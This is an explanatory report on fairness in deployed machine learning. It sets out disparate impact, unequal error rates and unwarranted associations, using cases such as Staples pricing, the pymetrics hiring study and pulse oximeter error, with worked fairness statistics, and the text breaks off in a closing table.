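# Disparate impact, unequal error rates and unwarranted associations: three distinct fairness problems in deployed machine learning

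## Three kinds of unfairness and the terms used to describe them

Fairness in machine learning is the study of software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make decisions about people, predict what they will do or describe them. Such software can serve some groups worse than others even when its builders didn't intend it. Three cases from 2012 to 2015 each involve a different kind of unfairness.

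In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that Staples, the office-supplies retailer, showed visitors to its website different prices depending on their location. Customers within 20 miles of a rival's shop got discounts, while less wealthy customers in areas with few such shops got higher prices, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The difference between richer and poorer customers here is in the outcome, which is the price.

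In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built a model, based on a winning entry in a public competition, to predict how many times a patient would visit hospital in the coming year. The model was accurate overall but made larger errors for older patients. It was the researchers' own model and was not used to set insurance premiums.

In 2015 Google's new Photos app, which tags uploaded pictures automatically, labelled a Black couple "gorillas". The app had also tagged dogs as horses that May, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. The two mistakes are technically similar, but calling Black people apes repeats an old claim that they are less than human.

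The Staples case is an example of disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention a group leads to a markedly worse outcome for that group. This may or may not be unlawful. The hospital model has unequal error rates, which means that a system is wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another. The gorilla label is an unwarranted association, which is a link between a group and a label, word or picture that nothing about the person justifies.

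### Why deleting race or age from the data does not help

Protected attributes are personal characteristics, such as race, sex and age, for which unequal treatment is suspect. Which other characteristics count depends on law, policy and context. For example, Tramèr and colleagues treated income as a protected attribute when they tested a simulated version of Staples' pricing.

Keeping the protected attribute out of a system doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs carry the same information. Staples' pricing rule did not use income, but it used location, which is related to income. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it is called a proxy. Proxies can be very accurate. A 2016 report on big data by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a study that combined Facebook "Likes" with limited survey data. According to the report, the researchers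 could predict a user's ethnic origin correctly 95% of the time and could tell Christians from Muslims 82% of the time. A developer who removed every feature that correlates with ethnicity might have little left to predict with.

Deleting the protected attribute mostly doesn't help with unequal errors or unfair labels. An image tagger works from pixels, so it has no race column to delete. A hospital model that never saw a patient's age would still have to make predictions for people whose hospital visits are hard to predict. Anyone checking a system for unfairness also has to know who belongs to which group. The method of Tramèr and colleagues assumes that the developer has the protected attributes or can get them from a source such as census data. A company that deletes the attribute everywhere may still have the same disparity but be unable to detect it.

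### The rates

Most fairness measures start from a few simple fractions. Suppose a program screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, and selects 400 of the qualified applicants and 50 of the unqualified ones.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 qualified ÷ 1,000 applicants | 50% |
| Selection rate | 450 selected ÷ 1,000 applicants | 45% |
| False negative rate | 100 qualified but rejected ÷ 500 qualified | 20% |
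| False positive rate | 50 unqualified but selected ÷ 500 unqualified | 10% |
| Precision | 400 qualified and selected ÷ 450 selected | 89% |

Mixing up the denominators of these measures causes much confusion. A qualified applicant who wants to know the risk of being wrongly rejected by a program should look at the false negative rate, which is calculated only over qualified people. An employer looking at the applications selected by the same program cares about precision, which is calculated only over selected people.

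The selection rate can be computed from the program's decisions alone, but computing the two error rates also requires knowing which applicants were actually qualified. Often nobody ever finds this out for the rejected applicants.

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the system predicts. It does not depend on the system. Base rates often differ between groups, sometimes because of earlier injustice. When they do, even a system that makes no errors selects the groups at different rates. For example, if half of one group and a third of another are qualified, selecting exactly the qualified people gives selection rates of 50% and 33%.

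To look for unfairness, an analyst calculates these rates for each group and compares them. Statistical parity requires selection rates to be equal across groups. The impact ratio measures how far a system falls short of parity by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the applicants in the table were the group with the highest rate and the program picked 36% of a second group, the second group's impact ratio would be 36 ÷ 45, or 0.8. Equalized odds requires the false positive and false negative rates each to be equal across groups, so the second group would also need rates of 10% and 20%. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. If 70% of the men who score 7 turn out to be qualified, 70% of the women who score 7 should as well.

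Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on how the system is used. In hiring, a false negative denies a qualified person a job. In fraud detection, "positive" means a person is under suspicion, so a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. Some systems do not fit the table. The hospital model predicts a number of visits, so it has no positives or negatives, and Tramèr and colleagues instead examined whether the size of its error grew with age. An image tagger outputs words. An analyst can count how often each group receives a given word, but has to know which words to count, and the rates in the table do not distinguish harmless wrong words from degrading ones.

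### Where the three-way division comes from

Tramèr and colleagues use the Staples prices, the hospital model and the Google Photos label as motivating examples for FairTest, a tool that helps developers find unfair effects in their own software. They treat such effects as a kind of bug and divide them according to what a developer has to do to find each one.

With a price, the developer already suspects a particular disparity and can test for it. An image tagger has too many possible outputs for anyone to list the offensive pairings beforehand, so the developer has to search for them. Unequal error rates needed separate treatment for a more theoretical reason. Tramèr and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier works, which defined fairness by comparing the proportion of each group that got a given outcome. They objected that this comparison can miss unfairness, because a system can give everyone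 the same outcome even when that outcome is correct for only some of them.

They call all three problems "unwarranted associations", and define one as a statistically significant association between a protected attribute and a system's output, within some meaningful subgroup of users, that has no accompanying explanatory factor. The broad term suits a testing tool, which can check prices, errors and labels for links with race or age, but it is less useful for telling the problems apart. From here on, this report uses "unwarranted association" only in the narrower sense given above, a link between a group and the content of an output.

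The explanatory factor in that definition matters for all three problems. It is a feature considered an acceptable basis for treating people differently, even if groups then fare differently. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where the explanatory factor is the department. In the half of the records they used for testing, 32% of women and 48% of men were admitted. But very few women applied to two departments that admitted about 65% of their applicants. When applicants are compared within the same department, the overall gap is no longer statistically significant, and the only department with a significant gap favoured women.

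Tramèr and colleagues treat whether a reason such as the department is acceptable as a matter of context and policy. That seems right, since no statistical test could settle the question. The Staples case raises the same difficulty. A critic could call distance from a rival's shop a proxy for income, while a retailer could call it an ordinary commercial reason for a discount. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the pricing counts as unfair depends on which one is treated as decisive.

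### Allocative, quality-of-service and representational harm

A second vocabulary, which many current writers prefer, dates from 2017. That year Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach contrasted allocative with representational harms in a conference paper, and Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, explained the distinction in a keynote to a large machine-learning conference. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes the definitions. An allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". A representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups", such as a race or a gender, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Google Photos was one of Crawford's examples.

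A system causes quality-of-service harm when it works less well for some groups. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022), a review of how computing researchers describe harm, gives speech recognition as an example. One study it cites found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People the software misunderstands have to change how they talk to get the same use out of it.

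Microsoft (2022) set a separate goal for each of the same three categories in its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for its product teams. For quality of service, a team must document any minimum performance level it sets for all groups and the largest performance gap between groups that it will accept. For allocation, it must document the largest acceptable gap between the rates at which groups receive resources or opportunities. For stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, it must plan and carry out an evaluation but need not set a numerical limit. Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing these risks are less advanced than those for the other two categories.

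Disparate impact corresponds roughly to allocative harm, unequal error rates to quality-of-service harm, and unwarranted associations to representational harm. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) explicitly connects the first pair, stating that allocative harm can lead to disparate impact.

The two vocabularies match only loosely, mainly because disparate impact and unequal error rates are patterns that an analyst can find in a system's records, whereas a harm is something that happens to people. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) object that the AI literature uses "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the effects. For systems that generate language, they classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as behaviours of the system, and define the representational harm as the effect in the world,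 which is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

Writers on quality-of-service harm usually have in mind a person using a product that works poorly for them, like the speaker whose words the software cannot recognize. An older patient would never use the hospital model, but an insurer might. If the insurer used it to set premiums, some patients could pay too much, an allocative harm produced by unequal errors. Shelby and colleagues make a similar point about video job applications, where poor service can deprive someone of an opportunity.

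Even the Staples case is a little hard to classify. Shelby and colleagues count differential pricing as an allocative harm because it costs people money. But the allocation goal in the Microsoft standard covers finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare, so the price of a stapler seems to fall outside it.

Representational harm is much wider than unwarranted association. Shelby and colleagues include the erasure of groups under it, and quote a woman in a lesbian partnership who was tired of searching for "lesbian wedding" and seeing straight weddings. Her complaint is about what the results leave out, since they contain no offensive label.

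A single failure can also belong in more than one category. After the Google Photos incident, the BBC reported that a Google executive said the company was working on longer-term fixes to both the content of labels, by identifying words to be careful about in photos of people, and the underlying error, by improving recognition of dark-skinned faces. Gizmodo reported that Crawford's keynote included Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is demeaning in itself, and an employer who looks up an applicant's name may also act on it.

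Types of harm often overlap. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type in about 80% of the articles they reviewed. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) later sorted 791 published measures of ethical qualities in AI systems by the primary harm each one indicates, and allowed for a secondary harm. For instance, a gap in the rate of favourable decisions can indicate an allocative harm when the decisions are about loans, or a representational harm when they reinforce a stereotype.

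## Disparate impact: how a neutral rule gives groups unequal outcomes

Disparate impact arises when a rule relies on a useful feature that one group has more often than another. This can happen without a mistake or a prejudiced programmer.

Suppose a lender notices that borrowers in some districts rarely default. It approves 90% of applicants from those districts and 50% of those from elsewhere, and it never asks about race. Black and white applicants from the same kind of district have the same chance of a loan. But 80% of white applicants live in low-default districts, compared with 30% of Black applicants. The approval rate for white applicants is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. For Black applicants it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%, or 62%. The impact ratio is 62 ÷ 82, or 0.76.

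The gap of 20 percentage points is the product of two other gaps. The share of applicants living in low-default districts differs by 50 points between the groups, and the approval rate differs by 40 points between the districts (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If either gap closed, the disparity would disappear. The lender controls the approval rates but not where people live, so a rule that is harmless in one city can be harmful in another where the groups are more segregated by district.

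The person who wrote the rule in this example could have spotted the problem. Training a machine-learning model automatically selects useful features, often in combinations that nobody chose, and the developers may not know that one of these features or combinations tracks race until they compare outcomes across racial groups.

### Redlining and its modern relatives

Redlining is the best-known case of location standing in for race. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by how risky it considered mortgage lending there, and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Appraisers counted Black residents against a neighbourhood, and Black neighbourhoods almost always got the lowest grade. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, used similar ratings and largely refused to insure loans in such areas.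 Families there struggled to buy homes, whatever their finances. Congress outlawed the practice in 1968, but many of the same neighbourhoods are still segregated, which is one reason American postcodes are so closely correlated with race.

In the original redlining, appraisers wrote race into their assessments, so it was not neutral. A modern effect resembles redlining when location, or something correlated with it, determines what people pay or whether they can get a service or credit, and members of a protected group mostly live in the areas with higher prices or less access.

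Amazon's same-day delivery is one example. In 2016 Bloomberg compared the service's coverage area with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area. In Boston, the service covered most of the city but left out Roxbury, a mainly Black neighbourhood in the middle of it. Amazon replied that race played no part and that it considered factors such as the number of Prime subscribers in an area and the distance to a warehouse. Within weeks it said it would extend the service to Roxbury and to excluded parts of New York and Chicago.

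Amazon had ordinary commercial reasons, and nothing suggests they were a pretext. But Prime is worth less to people who can't get same-day delivery, so fewer of them have a reason to subscribe, and the low number of subscribers then makes their area less likely to get same-day delivery.

### Simulating the Staples rule

Staples' discount for customers near a rival's shop also fits this pattern, though the groups differ by income rather than race. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a similar discount with about 494,000 imaginary visitors, whose incomes and locations they based on US census statistics. They gave the discount to everyone within 20 miles of an Office Depot shop and classed visitors with incomes below $50,000 as poorer.

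Nationwide, 6% of poorer visitors and 6% of richer visitors paid the high price. But among white Californians, 8% of poorer visitors (606 of 7,722) paid it, compared with 4% of richer ones (691 of 15,810). The gap was proportionally even wider among Black men in New York, though the numbers were small, with 52 of 1,253 poorer men and 8 of 945 richer men paying the high price.

| Simulated visitors | Poorer visitors paying the high price | Richer visitors paying the high price | Ratio of high-price rates (poorer ÷ richer) | Ratio of discount rates (poorer ÷ richer) |
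|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 6.1% | 5.7% | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| White Californians | 7.8% | 4.4% | 1.8 | 0.96 |
| Black men in New York | 4.2% | 0.8% | 4.9 | 0.97 |

Whether the rule looks unfair depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The last two columns describe the same visitors. Poorer white Californians were 1.8 times as likely as richer ones to pay the high price, which sounds serious, but 0.96 times as likely to get the discount, which sounds trivial.

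When almost everyone gets the good outcome, the ratio of good-outcome rates between two groups stays close to 1 even if one group gets the bad outcome much more often. For the discount ratio in California to fall to 0.8, more than 23% of poorer visitors would have to pay the high price, over five times the rate for richer visitors. An analyst who reports only one ratio can therefore make the same price rule look alarming or harmless, depending on which ratio they choose. The number of people affected is a useful check. If poorer white Californians had paid the high price at the same rate as richer ones, about 270 fewer of the 7,722 would have paid it.

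The simulation shows how a rule like this affects a realistic population, but not what Staples' customers actually paid. The California and New York groups are extreme cases because FairTest searches for the subgroups with the largest disparities, so most subgroups would show smaller ones. Still, the results show that a rule can affect groups about equally across a country but unequally within one state, a disparity that national figures hide.

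### The four-fifths rule and the test for chance

Almost any set of decisions shows some gap between groups, so an analyst needs to know how large a gap should cause concern. The most widely used threshold comes from American employment law, in guidelines from 1978 that were still in force at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact on a race, sex or ethnic group.

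The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. According to the National Law Review, courts have widely approved of the rule but warn against applying it mechanically, and some also test for statistical significance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, but researchers still use the rule as a benchmark.

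The four-fifths rule on its own ignores sampling error, which matters a great deal when there are few applicants. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in their decisions, Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applicants whose names suggested white men and 64.6% of those whose names suggested Black women. The impact ratio was 0.774, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. But the test used only 24 invented applicant profiles, and this was the only one of 34 comparisons to fall below the threshold. *AgentFairBench* treats the ratio as a reason to look further, not as a finding of adverse impact.

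The usual check for chance is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The numerator is the gap between the groups' rates, and the denominator is the typical size of gap that luck alone would produce. If the groups really had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so analysts conventionally call a gap that produces such a value statistically significant.

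Suppose an employer selects 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44%).

1. The impact ratio is 44 ÷ 60, or 0.73, which is below 0.8.
2. The combined selection rate p is 142 ÷ 250, or 0.568.
3. The bottom line is √[0.568 × 0.432 × (1/200 + 1/50)], or about 0.078.
4. The gap is 0.16, so z is 0.16 ÷ 0.078, or about 2.04.

The z-score is just above 1.96, and there is enough evidence to require a response from the employer. With half as many applicants and the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.73, but z would fall to about 1.4 and chance would be a reasonable explanation for the gap.

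With very large samples, the z-test has the opposite weakness. In the Staples simulation, the national difference between poorer and richer visitors was less than half a percentage point, yet z is about 7 because there were nearly half a million visitors. The gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is too small for most people to care about, so analysts often require a gap to fail both tests.

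### Four million job applications

The largest study of disparate impact in working hiring software, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), applies both tests. It covers about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. Software from a single vendor, pymetrics, screened every application. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that did not allow it to edit or veto the research.

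Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and in the study anyone above 0.5 counted as recommended. On average, 58% of applicants to a position were recommended. The employer makes the final decision, but a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues think a person is unlikely to look at applicants the software does not recommend.

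The games don't ask for a name, race or age. The vendor also tries to adjust each model to avoid adverse impact. Outside researchers, whose work the vendor funded, inspected seven models and found that their training included this constraint. If removing race from the inputs and correcting for adverse impact were enough, this software should have done well.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, White applicants had the highest recommendation rate, and every other group's impact ratio was above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had published similar pooled results. Averaging the impact ratios across positions gives a lower figure for Black applicants, 0.84, which is still above the threshold.

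Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
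|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

About one position in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

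These counts are fairly cautious. Hundreds of tests will produce some large gaps by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter standard under which no more than about 5% of flagged results should be false alarms. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6%.

Adverse impact was much more common in some kinds of work than in others. After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Women as a whole sent less than 1% of their applications to positions that disadvantaged them, but Black women sent 44% of theirs to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since dividing applicants by both race and sex creates more and smaller groups, and the highest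 rate among many small groups tends to be higher. Still, an audit that compared only men and women would have missed the adverse impact on Black women.

It is not known why games would disadvantage Black and Asian applicants. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Bommasani said that the gameplay features are unevenly distributed across racial groups, the same mechanism as in the lending example. Bana mentioned a game that measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and cited a friend's remark that someone at the poverty line may see risk very differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana guesses that such behaviour acts as a proxy for race, but the study has no causal evidence. Bana also pointed out that pymetrics trains its models on current employees, who are probably not very diverse. A model that selects people who play like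 them may favour people from similar backgrounds.

### How pooling hides a disparity

It may seem odd that software can pass overall and fail in so many individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, asks readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the figures might look like this:

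| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 0.63, against white applicants |
| Finance | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) | 0.63, against Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) | 1.00 |

The pooled selection rates are equal, but each job fails the four-fifths rule badly. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance is still at a disadvantage.

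Bana told Smith that this is roughly the pattern in the pymetrics data. The published counts suggest that exact reversals were rare, though, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution by fair models probably matters more. For example, ten jobs might each have 100 applicants from each group. The models for nine jobs recommend 60% of both groups, while the tenth recommends 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but pooling all ten gives 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95. A vendor with enough fair models could unintentionally hide a very unfair one by pooling the results.

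Even grouping similar jobs together hid most of the disparities. In business and financial occupations, 13.9% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but the impact ratio for these occupations combined was 0.83. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures cover just eight and ten positions.

Pooling the Berkeley admissions records had the opposite effect, creating a gap that mostly vanished within departments. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and neither the pooled nor the separate figures are automatically the right ones. It makes sense to compare groups at the level where someone makes the decision. At Berkeley that was the department, since each chose its own students, and for an employer it is the particular job being filled.

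Pooling sometimes makes sense because a job with 15 applicants will rarely produce a statistically significant result. The EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from places that used the same procedure in similar circumstances. But pooling different models for different jobs at 156 employers goes well beyond this. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing every position separately, and note that official guidance on New York City's hiring-software law appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data across employers.

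### One vendor, many employers

Because many employers use the same vendor, the same people may be rejected repeatedly. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Some models served more than one company, so someone who applied to two of those companies would get the same score from each.

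Bommasani and colleagues worry that reliance on one vendor can shut the same individuals and groups out of many jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes the exclusion of a whole social group more likely. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They add that a shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes can be traced to a single ranking. The pymetrics study gives this last point some support, because its 1,746 positions would have been harder to compare if each of the 156 employers had kept its own records in its own format.

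### How far the hiring results can be trusted

The biggest gap in the data is race, which about 60% of applicants did not report, either because they chose not to or because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them undercount, since they miss affected applicants and have to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who report their race may differ from those who do not.

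The study also covers only the software's recommendations, so Bommasani and colleagues do not know how each employer used them or who got the job. This matters because, under its guidelines, the EEOC ordinarily looks first at the whole selection process for a job and examines the separate steps only if the whole process has adverse impact. An employer could in principle offset unequal screening results at a later step, but it would have to consider people whom the software had not recommended.

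The data are also international, with London as the most common city, so the American law whose standard the study applies may not cover many of the positions. The data come from one vendor that uses games, and they end in 2022, so the results may not apply to software that reads CVs or to newer hiring tools based on language models.

None of this explains away the main result that a vendor actively trying to avoid adverse impact still produced it in dozens of positions. The study also doesn't show that human recruiters would do better. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That experiment measured something different, so the 7% and the 10.6% are not directly comparable, but it shows that hiring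 was unequal before this software was introduced.

### When groups really do differ

A common objection is that unequal outcomes may reflect real differences between groups. When base rates differ, even a system that makes no errors can fail the four-fifths rule, and equalising selection rates would mean rejecting some qualified people or selecting some unqualified ones. On this view, the rule penalises employers for inequalities they did not cause and cannot fix.

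The objection is right that an impact ratio cannot show that a decision was unfair. In the pymetrics study, for example, Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance at work, so they cannot say whether the applicants the software rejected would have been worse at the job.

Even when a procedure fails the four-fifths rule, the guidelines treat its adverse impact as discrimination only if the employer cannot justify the procedure, usually by showing that it measures something the job requires. According to an EEOC letter, the employer bears the burden of showing this, but a challenger may still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the employer's purposes with less impact on the group. This division of the burden seems sensible, because the employer chose the procedure and is much better placed than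 a rejected applicant to know why.

To justify a disparity, a real difference between groups must also be relevant to the decision. Some groups may take fewer risks in a balloon game, just as some live further from a rival's shop. That would explain the disparity, but an employer would still have to show that how people play the game is related to the job. Applicants' resemblance to current employees is not enough evidence on its own, because if the employer has mostly hired from one group, a model trained on its staff may learn what that group is like instead of what makes someone good at the work.

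## Unequal error rates, with medical prediction as the main case

The four-fifths rule compares how often groups get a favourable outcome, which makes sense when everyone wants the same outcome, such as a job or a discount. Patients want an accurate answer, whatever it is, so software can give two groups each answer at the same rate and still be wrong more often for one of them.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a disease that 100 people in each group have, and its software flags 100 men and 100 women for treatment.

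| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Ill but missed | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy but flagged | 10 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The impact ratio is 1 because the software flags women as often as men. But it misses half of the women who are ill and only a tenth of the men who are ill, and half of the women it flags are not ill.

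In the extreme case, a program tells every patient that they are healthy. If illness is twice as common in one group as in another, the program is wrong twice as often for the first group.

Unequal outcomes can also suit the people affected. Tramèr and colleagues trained a film recommender on ratings from 6,040 people and found that it suggested slightly better-rated films to men than to women, and to older people than to younger ones. After they accounted for whether each person had previously watched films with high or low average ratings, the difference between men and women was no longer significant, and the correlation with age fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The recommender was mostly suggesting films with average ratings similar to those of the films each person already watched.

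### Missed cases and false alarms

In diagnosis, a missed case is usually the worse error. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, point out that a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake from other symptoms. A sick patient whom the software labels healthy may get no treatment. If a hospital uses the software to decide who is seen first, that patient goes to the back of the queue.

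In fraud detection, a false alarm usually does more harm to an individual than a missed case does. A benefits office that misses a fraudulent claim loses some money, and the loss is spread over all taxpayers. If it flags an honest claimant, one household may lose its income until it can prove its innocence. Face matching by the police is similar, because a false match can lead to an arrest.

There are exceptions in both areas. A false alarm in cancer screening can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and a missed face match can leave a violent offender free.

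Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between missed illnesses and false alarms. Software might be wrong about 10% of the people in each of two groups, but if all the errors are missed illnesses in one group and unnecessary follow-up appointments in the other, the groups face very different risks.

### Too few examples and different symptoms

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over its training examples. If a group supplies 3% of the examples, halving the model's errors for that group reduces the total by about as much as cutting everyone else's errors by 1.5%. Training therefore gives small groups little weight. In the Boston X-ray collection that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, about 68% of the images with a recorded race came from white patients, 3% from Asian patients and 0.3% from Native American patients.

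The same shortage makes the problem hard to detect. A group with few people in the training data usually has few in the test data too, and an error rate based on a handful of patients is unreliable.

A different problem arises when one model is used for groups whose symptoms differ. For example, a disease might cause chest pain in most men and tiredness in most women. A simple model that gives each symptom a fixed weight can't fit both patterns well, and will be less accurate for whichever sex has fewer cases in the data. A more flexible model could learn both patterns, but only if it has enough cases of each and some way to tell men from women. Removing sex from the data could therefore make the errors more unequal.

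Collecting more examples helps with both of these problems. It helps much less when one group's measurements are worse, when that group's outcomes are harder to predict, or when the recorded answers are skewed.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light. A blood sample from an artery gives a more direct measurement, and hospitals often take these samples from very ill patients, so researchers can compare the two readings.

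Researchers at the University of Michigan Hospital compared oximeter readings with blood samples from patients who were receiving oxygen between January and July 2020. They had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients, each pair taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a low level, under 88%, in 99 of 2,778 cases for white patients (3.6%) and 88 of 749 for Black patients (11.7%). Adjusting for age, sex and circulation hardly changed the gap. In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 6.2% for white patients and 17.0% for Black patients.

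These percentages are out of all reassuring readings. A nurse can use them to judge how far to trust a reading of 94%, but they don't measure the share of all patients with low oxygen whom the device misses.

Medical machine-learning systems can use oximeter readings as input. A model given a reading of 94% cannot detect that the true figure is 86%. Adding oximeter readings from more patients to the training data won't fix this unless the data also include blood samples. If the developers use oximeter readings to decide which patients were actually short of oxygen, their tests will not reveal the error.

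The evidence on these patients' outcomes is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients than in white patients, with other minority groups in between. Patients with it fairly consistently had worse outcomes. But the studies were few and used different methods, and the review found too little evidence for a firm conclusion about racial disparities in the resulting harm.

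Until recently, manufacturers had little reason to look for the problem. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended that they test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. Two people are far too few to reveal a difference like the one in Michigan. A newer draft of the guidance recommends testing at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still described it as a draft in June 2026.

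Even the 2013 advice had a limited effect. Sleep Review, another trade publication, reports on a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

### FairTest's hospital-visit predictor

Some groups' outcomes are harder to predict even when the measurements are accurate. Suppose that in a given year nine in ten younger patients never go to hospital and one in ten goes once, while half of older patients never go and half go four times. If nothing in the records distinguishes patients within each age group, a prediction close to zero is nearly right for most younger patients. Predicting the older group's average of two visits is off by two for every patient in it.

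Tramèr and colleagues built a hospital model using insurance claims for 86,359 patients and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The average error was 0.42, which they considered low. Using FairTest, they found that the error grew steadily with age, most strongly among patients who had previously needed urgent care. In that group, the average error was 1.07 for patients aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger ones.

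It is not entirely clear what units these errors are in. The text describes 0.42 as the average difference between the true and predicted number of visits. But the model predicts the logarithm of one plus the number of visits, and the graphs of error against age use that scale, so the figures are probably logarithmic. The difference matters:

| Average error | If the unit is visits | If the unit is logarithmic, predictions this far off for a patient who makes 3 visits |
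|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (younger) | A third of a visit | 1.9 or 4.6 visits |
| 1.07 (aged 61 to 99) | About one visit | 0.4 or 10.7 visits |

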